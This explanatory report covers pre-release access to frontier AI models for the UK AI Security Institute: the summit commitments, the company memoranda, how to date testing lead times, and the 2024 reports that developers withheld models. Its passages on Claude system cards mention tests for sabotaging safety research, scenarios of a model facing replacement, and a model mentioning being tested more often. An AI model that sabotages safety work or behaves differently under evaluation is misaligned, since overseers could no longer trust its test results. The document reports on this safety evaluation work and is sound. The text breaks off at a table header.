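# Which frontier AI developers gave the UK AI Security Institute access to models before release, and how early

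## The AI Security Institute and what companies promised it

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation in the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, before public release where possible. Companies that train AI at or near the highest level of general capability are called frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Pre-deployment access means that a developer lets outside testers use a model before releasing it to anyone else. No British law requires developers to give this access.

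The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and backed with £100 million. In November 2023, at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the government made the taskforce permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute. It took its present name on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. According to its website, AISI has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. The site lists pre-deployment access among AISI's resources, along with funding and computing power. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as its directors in November 2026.

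The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, set out what it would test for. Testers would check for misuse, such as whether a model makes it easier to commit cybercrime, work with dangerous biology or chemistry, or acquire weapons, and for harm to society through manipulation, bias or discrimination. They would also attack developers' safeguards and look for signs that people could lose control of a system, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself without help. In its account of its first year, the AI Security Institute described much the same programme, with the work on misuse concentrated on chemical, biological and cyber capabilities.

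AISI has no power over whether a model is released. Its founding paper says that the institute is not a regulator, will not certify any system as safe, and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Ministers also acknowledged there that the programme would depend on access to the companies' systems. Earlier in 2023 Sunak, then Prime Minister, had announced that leading AI companies would give the taskforce "priority access". That pledge did not pass automatically to the new institute. The UK government wrote only that it would "seek" the same access for AISI, which could not demand it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that AISI still relies on the developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change that.

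### The Bletchley testing agreement

When people say that AI companies promised to let Britain test their models, they usually mean the outcome of a session between political and industry leaders on the last day of the Bletchley summit. The published record is a short, unsigned chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It lists ten company names: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. (Google owns Google DeepMind, so these are nine corporate groups.) Ten countries and the European Union also took part. China did not, though it had joined the summit's general declaration the day before.

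The statement's wording is weak. The leaders "recognised the importance of bringing together" governments and developers to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. Tests of dangerous capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed", but this appears in a passage about the role of governments, and no company commits to anything there. A separate passage makes developers responsible for devising and carrying out safety testing "through evaluations, transparency, and other appropriate measures", which a company could do without ever giving a model to a government.

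The statement also ties each government's role to where a model is developed. Governments accepted a role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", under their own laws, and in working with other governments "as appropriate". Nearly all the companies on the list are American. Mistral is French, and only Google DeepMind is based in London. Read strictly, the statement gives the US government the lead on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, with Britain as a possible partner. The same passage preserves governments' right to protect their citizens wherever a model is deployed, but that right concerns what governments may do at home. It does not require American companies to send the British government anything before release.

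The agreement lacks the details needed to check whether it was kept. It covers "frontier" models and the "next generation", but doesn't define whether a minor update or a smaller version of an existing model counts. It also sets no minimum time for "before" deployment, so one day would qualify as well as three months.

The Bletchley wording also doesn't cover the depth of access, which matters a good deal. Testers with an ordinary customer's account can put questions to a model and read the answers. But a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it, so AISI's listed methods also include trying to get round the safeguards and fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on material chosen for the test. How far testers get with either may depend on what the developer agrees to provide. A company could give AISI only a login a week before release and remain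 within the Bletchley wording.

The statement also sets no consequence for a bad result. It includes no threshold at which a company must delay a release, and no procedure for handling disagreements between testers and developer. In the founding paper, the UK government wrote that it was "developing processes" for companies to respond to AISI's findings, and that evaluations were not pass/fail tests.

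### Sunak's version

The stronger promise comes from *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), which announced that "like-minded governments and AI companies have today reached a landmark agreement" and would work together on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". Sunak also welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models".

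That last remark is the relevant one for AISI because it is about access and about Britain specifically. It does not appear in the chair's statement or in the UK government's press release of the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, which describes a "plan" for testing both before and after deployment. The press office quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was excited to see the institute launch and hoped it would speed up progress, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who welcomed it and looked forward to "partnering closely". Neither mentioned handing over an unreleased model.

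Press reports that day differed on what had been agreed. Quartz named four companies that, by Sunak's account, had agreed to deepen access: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection AI. The chair's statement listed ten. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. The headline of LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) went further than Sunak had, because it suggests a power to reject models, which nobody had given AISI. The LBC report itself strongly suggests that the agreement was voluntary, since Sunak told journalists that "binding requirements" would probably be needed in future but that for now it was better to move quickly without laws.

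Sunak's speech is evidence that some companies agreed to something beyond the chair's statement. He spoke in public, at a summit their leaders had attended, and by his government's account leading companies had already pledged priority access to the taskforce. But nobody published the content of that agreement, so there is no standard for judging whether a particular company broke it. When press reports in 2024 accused several developers of breaking their word, the accusers could cite the speech, while the developers could reply that they had not failed to do anything in the chair's statement.

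### Seoul, May 2024

Six months later, at a follow-up summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had made voluntary commitments of their own. The text is available in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The sixteen included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, setting out which risks it would treat as intolerable and what it would do about them.

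In the first paragraph of the commitments, the companies agreed to assess the risks of their models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should also consider, "as appropriate", the results of evaluations by independent evaluators, "their home governments", or other bodies those governments think suitable. This commits the companies to considering any outside results that exist, but it does not require them to make the tests possible or specify how many days before release testers should get access.

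The text defines "home government" as the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. None of the original sixteen companies has its headquarters in Britain, and this time Google DeepMind is not listed separately from its American parent. AISI can therefore be involved either as an independent evaluator that a company chooses or as a body that the company's home government finds acceptable. The second route gives the US government a say over British testing of American models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their reviews.

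The commitments on disclosure are a little firmer. Companies agreed to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their undertakings, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share what they cannot publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, as appropriate. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) starts from these two passages, which leave the question in its title unsettled. The companies also agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models. A developer that shares nothing with AISI can meet this commitment by disclosing that it involves no outsiders. The commitment still gives developers a reason to name their outside testers publicly, which helps anyone trying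 to establish who tested which models.

Seoul did improve on Bletchley when it came to consequences. The companies undertook not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in their frameworks. But each company sets its own thresholds, with outside advice, and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. A worrying result from AISI would inform that judgement but not determine it.

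### CAISI

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. In 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum to develop tests for the most advanced models together and to exchange information and staff, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. By the end of its first year AISI had begun joint testing with the American institute. A later technology pact between the two countries, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, renewed the partnership under CAISI's new name and added work on standards for measuring AI models. These agreements are between governments and create no right of access to any company's models. CAISI's position has since weakened. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported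 in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

### The memoranda of 2025

The British government had no law to rely on, so it made agreements with individual companies. The first, with Anthropic, came in February 2025, at the same time as AISI's change of name, and Computer Weekly reported that ministers planned more with other "leading AI companies". OpenAI followed in July and Google DeepMind in December. All three agreements are memoranda of understanding, which record what the parties intend to do. They deal mostly with economic growth and the use of AI in public services, and each includes about a paragraph on AISI.

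Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* on 13 February 2025. In it, Anthropic and Kyle's department agree to "continue their research collaboration" through AISI to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The word "continue" confirms that they were already working together. The memorandum does not promise access to models before release or specify how many days in advance access would be given.

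OpenAI's memorandum is even vaguer. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, which the UK government published on 21 July 2025, the two sides will collaborate to improve understanding of capabilities and risks. This "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI through a new programme for sharing technical information, which is different from giving AISI access to a model. This memorandum also doesn't provide for access before release or a fixed period for testing.

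The Google DeepMind text comes closest to a promise. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, published on 11 December 2025, the company agrees to provide AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models". The arrangement runs for 36 months from the last signature, until about the end of 2028. The memorandum does not mention release dates or set a minimum number of days, although the parties may well have meant "priority" as "before release". It also gives British scientists "priority access" to a list of Google DeepMind's research tools, where the phrase need mean no more than getting access ahead of other users.

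On the same day, Google DeepMind and AISI announced a separate memorandum on joint research, which covers shared data and joint publications. Its first topics are monitoring models' written reasoning and AI's effect on the economy. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes the memorandum as building on "existing work together on frontier model testing", so the testing itself is covered by some earlier arrangement.

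The memoranda do not describe that arrangement, for Google DeepMind or for the others. All three are voluntary, not legally binding, and "without prejudice" to any binding agreements between the parties. Separate contracts could therefore set terms on access and confidentiality that are much more precise than anything the government has published. Practice has certainly gone beyond the published wording. According to the lawyer Whittaker's summary in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI both described in October 2025 their voluntary work with AISI and CAISI to find weaknesses in their safeguards. The British government's own account referred to deep access to the companies' systems.

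Publicly, the UK government is still making requests of AI companies. According to its *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked them on 30 November 2026 to be "transparent and responsible" and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models.

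## How to establish whether a model was shared and how early

None of these agreements specifies how many days before release AISI gets access, so readers have to work out the timing for a particular model from what the developer and AISI published afterwards. The main source is usually the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe how the model was tested. A card can run to about 150 pages, with AISI's part taking up one or two.

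### What to look up

The first step is to find the release date, meaning the first day on which customers or the public can use the model. System cards are a poor source for this because some give only the month. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has only "September 2025" on the cover, and on its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its models, Anthropic (2026) also lists release dates by month. Practice may be improving, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 has a full date, 30 June 2026. Where the card gives only a month, the launch announcement or a news report from the day is good evidence, because a launch is a public event.

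The next step is to find a statement, from the developer or from AISI, that AISI had the model before that date. The terms "pre-deployment" and "pre-release" are sufficient evidence, but "tested by" and "shared with" are not, because they could also describe access after release. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, published a clear example. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a "joint pre-deployment evaluation" by the British and American institutes and gives the release date as 5 December 2024. This establishes that AISI had o1 before release, but working out how early also requires the date AISI got access.

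The date of first access is the hardest date to find. Often the best available substitute is the day testing began. Testers may well have had the model for some days by then, so a lead time counted from that day needs an "at least" in front of it.

It also helps to know how long the testing lasted and which snapshot AISI tested. A snapshot is a version of a model saved at a particular point in its development. Developers often keep training the model after sharing a snapshot, so the version customers get may behave differently. Labels such as "early" and "late" don't help much in identifying the snapshot. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic says it gave outside testers "late pre-deployment snapshots", while on the next page AISI refers to "an early snapshot". Both may accurately describe the same snapshot, if it came late in training but before the final version.

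### Lead time, testing window and working days

Lead time is the number of calendar days between AISI's first access to a model and the model's release. The testing window is the number of days AISI spent testing. It can be much shorter than the lead time, because testers need time to set up beforehand and to write up afterwards. People quote both as "how long the testers had".

The clearest examples come from testers other than the Institute. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by Michael Chen (miclchen), lists how long outside evaluators had with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received OpenAI's o1-preview on 3 September 2024 and tested it until 9 September. OpenAI released it on 12 September, so the lead time was nine days and the testing window six. METR received its first version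 of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release on 7 August, and its evaluation took three weeks.

A testing period can also run past the release. OpenAI's outside testers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, but the model came out on 13 May, so only about two and a half of those nearly four months were pre-release testing.

Accounts can also seem to conflict when one counts in working days. For OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Chen found "15 days" in the system card and "three weeks" in METR's own report on what appears to be the same work. Fifteen working days is three weeks, so the two accounts probably agree, but a reader who took the 15 as calendar days would see a gap of six days between them.

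The difference between business days and calendar days matters most when someone compares a model's testing time with a standard. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days are appropriate for most model evaluations. That is four weeks, or 28 calendar days. A model with seven calendar days of lead time therefore had a quarter of that period, though dividing 7 by 20 would wrongly give about a third.

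One consistent way to count working days is to include the day of access and exclude the day of release, weekends and public holidays. Other conventions can change a short window by a day, so a one-day difference between two models may not mean much.

### Which sources to trust

A system card that gives dates is the best evidence, because the developer knows when it handed the model over and is making a public claim about a named model that AISI could contradict. The evidence is stronger if the card also reproduces AISI's own account of the testing, because then both parties vouch for the date.

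AISI's own reports are the next source. They are at least as good as a card for establishing whether AISI had access, and perhaps better, since a company gains more than AISI does from a claim that outsiders checked its model. They are less useful for working out how early AISI had the model, because they mainly cover its findings and sometimes appear months after the release.

Government statements are weaker evidence because they tend to be general. The UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) describes AISI as testing leading systems "before and after deployment". This is true of the programme as a whole, but it isn't evidence about any particular model. Ministers also have an interest in defending the programme, and Sunak's Bletchley speech is a reason for caution.

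Press reports are weaker evidence of access than all of these. A report that quotes a named official or company spokesperson is much better than one that relies on unnamed people, because the named person can be asked again and will look foolish if a document later shows otherwise. Unnamed sources should count for least, but they still matter because if a refusal comes out at all, it may well come from someone who will not give a name. Neither a developer that turned AISI down nor AISI itself, which depends on developers' goodwill, has much reason to announce it.

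### When the card does not mention AISI

A system card that doesn't mention AISI doesn't establish whether AISI had access to the model. The developer may have refused access, but it may also have given access under terms that kept the work confidential, or published the card before AISI had anything to report.

Pre-release access is sometimes confidential. In May 2024 AISI announced that it had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed", but it named neither the model nor the developer, so a reader could not have matched the test to a particular system card.

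A model card that doesn't mention AISI may suggest that AISI had no access if the developer named AISI in its previous three cards, or if the card thanks several other outside testers for work on the same risks. The omission is also slightly less likely to be habit if the company is bound by the Seoul commitment on disclosure. Even then, the reasonable conclusion is "no evidence of access", because a claim that AISI did not have the model needs a positive statement from someone in a position to know.

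It also helps to check that the card is the current version. Anthropic revised the Claude Opus 4.5 card on 24 November, 25 November and 5 December 2025. Those changes were unrelated to AISI, but a developer could add a paragraph about outside testing in a later revision.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The evidence for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is about as strong as any available. In its system card, Anthropic reproduced a passage in which AISI dates its first access to 22 September 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the launch on 29 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* referred readers to the system card, so the model and the card came out together.

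AISI had seven calendar days from Monday 22 September to the launch on Monday 29 September, five of which were working days (Monday to Friday).

The testing window must have been shorter than the lead time, because AISI had to finish its summary in time for Anthropic to include it in the card published on the 29th. Neither party published a figure for the window, but Anthropic acknowledges that its outside testers sent their findings "on fairly short notice". AISI called the work "a preliminary exploration". It covered signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intends, and included scenarios in which the model learns that it will be replaced.

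Charnock and colleagues give two versions of the figure. They write in a footnote that AISI and Apollo Research, another outside tester, "received less than a week to evaluate" the model, but in the body of the paper that outside evaluators had "only 1 week of access". The two are compatible if the first refers to testing time and the second to lead time. Both come from Anthropic's card, so the paper does not independently confirm the date. The card's section on outside testing gives no date for Apollo, so the claim that Apollo had less than a week rests on the assumption that it got the model at about the same time as AISI.

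### Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 again reproduces a summary by AISI, according to which testing "began on 13th November and lasted 8 days". This gives a testing window, which the Sonnet card lacks, but not the date AISI first had access.

Chen dates the release to 24 November 2025. The card's cover gives only the month, but the first entry in its list of corrections, also dated 24 November, refers to a "previous version", so the card was already out by then. AISI may have had the model before it started testing on 13 November, so the lead time was at least eleven calendar days, or seven working days.

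The eight days are almost certainly calendar days. Eight working days from Thursday 13 November would have ended on Monday 24 November, the day of the release, but Anthropic had already put AISI's results in the card by then. Eight calendar days would have ended on 20 November and included six working days.

Another reason to say "at least" is that the dates cover only AISI's tests for misalignment, which concentrated on whether the model would sabotage safety research. Near the end of the card, Anthropic reports that AISI and CAISI also ran pre-deployment tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, on cyber capabilities and on the model's safeguards, but it gives no dates for them. Some of these tests could have begun before 13 November, in which case the lead time was longer than the card's dates show.

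| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest dated event | AISI gets access, 22 September 2025 | AISI starts testing, 13 November 2025 |
| Release | 29 September 2025 | 24 November 2025 |
| Lead time in calendar days | 7 | at least 11 |
| Lead time in working days | 5 | at least 7 |
| Testing window | no figure, under 7 days | 8 days |
| Snapshot | "early" (AISI), "late" (Anthropic) | "early" (AISI), "pre-release" (Anthropic) |

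AISI had at least four more days of lead time with Opus 4.5 than with Sonnet. The cards' figures of seven days for Sonnet and eight for Opus cannot be compared directly, because the first is a lead time and the second is a testing window. The longer lead time does not necessarily mean that the Opus 4.5 results describe the released model any better, because Anthropic found that the final version mentioned being tested somewhat more often than AISI's snapshot had.

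### How far to rely on Chen's list

Chen says that Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's AI models, did the research for the list, which Chen spot-checked and corrected. Chen asks readers who need verified information to go to the original documents.

The list's AISI dates for the two models above match the system cards, but the list has small errors elsewhere. Chen attributes the "less than a week" footnote to "Stein et al.", though it matches word for word the footnote in the paper by Charnock and colleagues. The Sonnet 4.5 entry also combines "fairly short notice" and "very rapid turnaround" into one description of the arrangement with AISI and Apollo. In the system card, the two phrases are about 55 pages apart, and the second is from a general thank-you to all the outside testers.

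The list also mixes units, so comparing its figures can mislead even when each is correct. For AISI, it gives seven days before launch for Sonnet 4.5, eight days of testing for Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6.

Chen included only models with a published duration and warns that the list may not be representative. AISI appears in three entries, all for Anthropic models. This is good evidence that Anthropic published more about timing than its competitors did, but it does not show that AISI tested only Anthropic's models, since AISI also evaluated OpenAI's o1. The latest model on the list dates from April 2026. The list is most useful for finding the source documents, which are better to cite than the list itself.

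### Common errors

The most common mistake is to read "tested by AISI" or "shared with AISI" as meaning before release. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for a tendency to sabotage safety research. AISI's summary of the work on the three Anthropic models lists Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and "a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5". Only the last is evidence of early access. A study like this can confirm access before release but can't rule it out, since the system card shows that AISI also had Sonnet 4.5 early, two months before, for a different set of tests.

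Another mistake is to count from the wrong release. Suppose a company opens a model to a dozen approved customers on the 1st of the month, gives it to AISI on the 8th and opens it to everyone on the 22nd. AISI then had the model two weeks before general release, but a week after the first customers. It is sensible to give both release dates and label the earlier one as a limited release. If a company puts out an "experimental" version that anyone can use, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, that counts as the general release.

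The number of models AISI has studied also does not show how many it received before release. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two years of research on "more than 30 frontier systems". The report covers models released from 2022 onwards, but AISI did not exist until November 2023, so it cannot have tested the earliest of them before release. The report also includes open-source models, which anybody can download.

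The first-year total also doesn't show how many models AISI tested before release. MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* attributes the total of 16 to officials, but that year included an April 2024 exercise that AISI ran on models already available to the public. Subtracting one total from the other doesn't help, because nothing shows that AISI counted the same way both times.

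Codenames are a newer difficulty. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026), the newest model in a study that AISI published on 2 December 2026 is called DERWENT, and AISI has not disclosed whose it is. In the study's summary, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026) write that they tracked models' behaviour "in our pre-deployment testing of frontier models". That phrase and the codename make it likely that DERWENT was unreleased when AISI tested it. This is still an inference, because the phrase describes the work in general and not DERWENT specifically.

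A record of access can therefore list DERWENT only as an unidentified model, without a developer, release date or lead time. Guessing the developer by elimination would be unwise because so many tests go unreported. If a company later releases the model under a commercial name and mentions AISI in the system card, the record could also count it twice.

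## The 2024 reports that companies withheld their models

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let AISI test their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. Campaigners and MPs took this as a sign that companies were breaking the promise they made at Bletchley. The evidence is fairly good for Anthropic and weaker for OpenAI and Meta, and much of it comes from anonymous sources.

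### February: the companies ask questions

In a progress report dated 5 February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) said it had "begun pre-deployment testing" of advanced AI systems, but it did not name them.

By 7 February the Financial Times had reported that the companies were getting impatient. Gale (2024) summarised their complaints for China Daily in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*. The companies wanted AISI to work faster, and to tell them how long the tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault. People close to the companies pointed out that no law required them to change or delay a product because of a test.

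Both questions were reasonable, since the Bletchley statement had left them open. The complaints are also weak evidence that at least one company had already shared a model, because a company that had shared nothing would have little reason to complain about slow testing. But a company still negotiating might have asked the same questions.

AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, replied on LinkedIn that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released" and that AISI was now doing it. A government spokesperson told the Financial Times that testing was under way and that the government would expect developers to act on any risks before launch. Gale reports no timetable in either reply.

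Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that the British government had access to its models for research and safety purposes, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment, according to the Indian news site LatestLY (2024). Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* gives only one example of a model in testing, Google's Gemini Ultra. Both outlets were rewriting the Financial Times's report, so they count as one source. It is also unclear from Google DeepMind's comment whether the government's access began before release.

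That month AISI acknowledged that it did not have the capacity to test "all released models" and would focus on the most advanced, according to a Guardian article that Faculty, a London AI company, reprinted. So if a model was released untested, the developer may have refused access, or AISI may never have asked for it. The second explanation is hard to believe for a leading developer's best model.

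### March: the Budget and Claude 3

The government made its first specific claim of success with the Budget on 6 March 2024, when the Chancellor confirmed that AISI had conducted the first evaluations by any government of "frontier AI models before and after release" (UK Government, *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*, 2024).

The plural suggests several early tests. Hogarth was more precise in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), which says the Chancellor announced that AISI had tested "a frontier model" before deployment. Both versions could be true if AISI had tested one model before release and others afterwards. One early test is the safer count, because AISI ran the tests and had no obvious reason to understate their number.

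So at least one developer had shared an unreleased model within about four months of the Bletchley summit. The February and April press reports make Google DeepMind the most likely candidate, but this is an inference.

Anthropic released its Claude 3 family of models in the same month. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, described Claude 3 in its newsletter as the most powerful language model then available to the public. Claude 3 should therefore have fallen under the Bletchley agreement if any model did.

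### April: what Politico reported

On 17 April, before Politico's article came out, Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science and technology committee, asked whether AISI had seen the new models that leading developers were about to release. According to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, replied that AISI was testing models before and after deployment, "in line with the agreement we made at Bletchley Park". She would not say which models because that was "highly commercially sensitive information".

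Clark had not asked for a list, and Donelan could have said yes without giving one. That is suggestive, though ministers often give a prepared answer regardless of the facts.

Two days later, on 19 April, Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to release their next models and that neither had given AISI access for testing before release. Anthropic had not yet allowed such testing either, and had released Claude 3 without it. Of the four companies, only Google DeepMind had given AISI pre-release access, to its Gemini model.

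Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and said that Anthropic was working with AISI on how governments might do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary, others at the companies worried that testing could leak trade secrets or slow releases.

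The claim about Claude 3 is the best supported, because it concerns a past event that Jack Clark was in a position to know about. If AISI had tested Claude 3 before release, Clark could have told Politico so. Instead, Clark said the two sides were still working out how such testing might be done, which fits the report much better than it fits a completed test.

The claims about OpenAI and Meta concern models that had not yet been released. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May, 24 days after Politico's article. AISI's later misalignment tests of Claude Opus 4.5 took eight days, so there was still time for a test of that length before the release. The article is therefore evidence that OpenAI had not shared its next model by mid-April, but not evidence that OpenAI released GPT-4o before AISI had seen it.

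"Withheld" may also be the wrong word. A company that has not granted access may have refused outright, or its lawyers may still be negotiating the contract. Clegg's remark sounds like a refusal, and Clark's sounds like an unfinished negotiation.

### The case against the story

In AISI's progress report of 20 May, Hogarth wrote that AISI had seen "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing and would share more in due course. This does not contradict the reports that companies withheld their models, because "engagement" could include talks like Anthropic's about how testing might work. The only early test that Hogarth mentioned was the one from the Budget. If several companies had shared models by then, AISI could have given the number without naming them.

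Hogarth also came to describe the promise in weaker terms. In February he said companies had agreed to let governments test their models before release. In May he said they had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations", a promise that is closer to the published Bletchley statement and much harder to break.

AISI published its first test results on the same day, but they don't help. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) describes five models from "major labs", which AISI identified only by colours: red, purple, green, blue and yellow. All five were already public. (In a later post, AISI put the number at four.)

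A commenter on an internet forum disputed Politico's article more directly. The commenter reported hearing privately, from people at AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, that the article was "very wrong" and that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before deployment. According to the commenter, these people could not say more because information about unreleased models was secret.

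The comment is weaker evidence than Politico's report. Politico had four sources, and a reporter generally knows who the sources are and can question them. Readers of the comment have to trust both the writer and the people the writer spoke to, and they can't tell which company was involved. Both sets of sources may also have had motives. Somebody who wanted to press the companies would have had a reason to talk to Politico, while AISI's staff had a working relationship with those companies to protect.

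Still, the comment challenges the part of the story most likely to be wrong. A person at AISI or at Anthropic could know for certain that Claude 3 went out untested. But to know that *only* Google DeepMind had shared anything, a source would need to know about every company's dealings with AISI, including those under confidentiality agreements, and four well-placed people could easily have missed one.

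Both accounts could also be largely true. Anthropic could have released Claude 3 without a test in March and begun sharing a later model in the spring. Anthropic did give AISI its next model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before releasing it in June 2024. This sequence fits the comment's explanation for the secrecy, that the models were not yet out, but no public document confirms it.

### Was there a promise to break?

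Other critics doubted that the companies had promised anything. The Center for AI Safety had concluded from Politico's article that AI companies "should not be trusted to follow through on safety commitments" that conflict with their business interests. One reader commented that there seemed to be no good source for the commitment. Another thought the companies had probably made a verbal or handshake agreement and violated its spirit, because none of them denied making one when Politico asked for comment. The Center then rewrote its opening paragraph to set out the evidence more clearly.

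The companies' silence is relevant, but they were negotiating with AISI at the time and may have stayed silent because publicly contradicting the Prime Minister could have harmed the talks.

Matt Clifford, who had been Sunak's representative for the summit, gave better evidence. *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, reports that he told MPs after the summit that nine leading developers had agreed to work with governments on pre-deployment testing for the most extreme risks. Together with Sunak's speech, his account makes some agreement on early testing likely. But "work with governments" need not mean that every company would give every model to Britain.

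### Parliament asks for names

The committee published its report on 28 May 2024. It had reason to care about access because Emran Mian, a senior official, had told MPs that AISI ran its own tests partly so that the companies would not be the only ones assessing their own models.

The MPs were careful about the allegation itself. They were "concerned by suggestions" that AISI had been unable to get unreleased models, and wrote that this would undermine its mission "if true". Then they asked the government to disclose:

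- which models AISI had tested before deployment, how, and with what findings
- whether developers had made changes as a result, or had declined to make changes when asked
- which models AISI had been unable to get, and why
- the name of any developer that had refused access, with its justification.

The committee's report does not corroborate Politico's, because Politico was its source for the claims about individual companies. *Safety first?* (2024), published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, eleven days before the committee's report, does not corroborate it either, because it cites "recent reporting" for the claim that three of the four major developers had failed to provide access. It lists the companies that had promised access as Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and omits Meta, which was one of the three companies in Politico's story.

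The MPs wrote in their report that a refusal would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley. The press release, which WiredGov carried, made the claim firmer by omitting the word "reported".

Like MPs, Computer Weekly could not find out whether AISI had tested all the models that companies had agreed to share. The magazine put the question to the technology department for its article *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, but the department did not respond.

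A general election then brought in a Labour government, which had to respond. Parliament published the response on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report, as the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *1st Special Report* (2025). Whittaker writes in *Governance of AI* that, according to the government, AISI was working with multiple developers. The government said it could not publish many of the details, which were commercially sensitive.

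Commercial sensitivity is a decent reason for not discussing an unreleased model, but a poor one for keeping quiet about Claude 3, which had been on sale for ten months. It is also hard to see what trade secret the government would reveal by naming a company that had refused access.

The government did acknowledge in its reply that work was continuing on securing access agreements with frontier developers for testing before and after deployment, according to Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, a summary by another law firm. So at least some of those agreements were unfinished more than a year after Bletchley. The government also promised a law to put AISI on a statutory footing, but its stated purpose was to strengthen AISI's role in "voluntary collaboration" with developers, which would not by itself have obliged anyone to hand over a model.

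Ministers still decline to comment on which models are being tested. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested".

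### What can be stated as fact

AISI tested at least one unreleased frontier model by 6 March 2024. The government did not name the developer, and its published statements from the period accuse no company of refusing. For the individual companies, the evidence supports only the following:

| Developer | Access before release, November 2023 to May 2024 | Basis |
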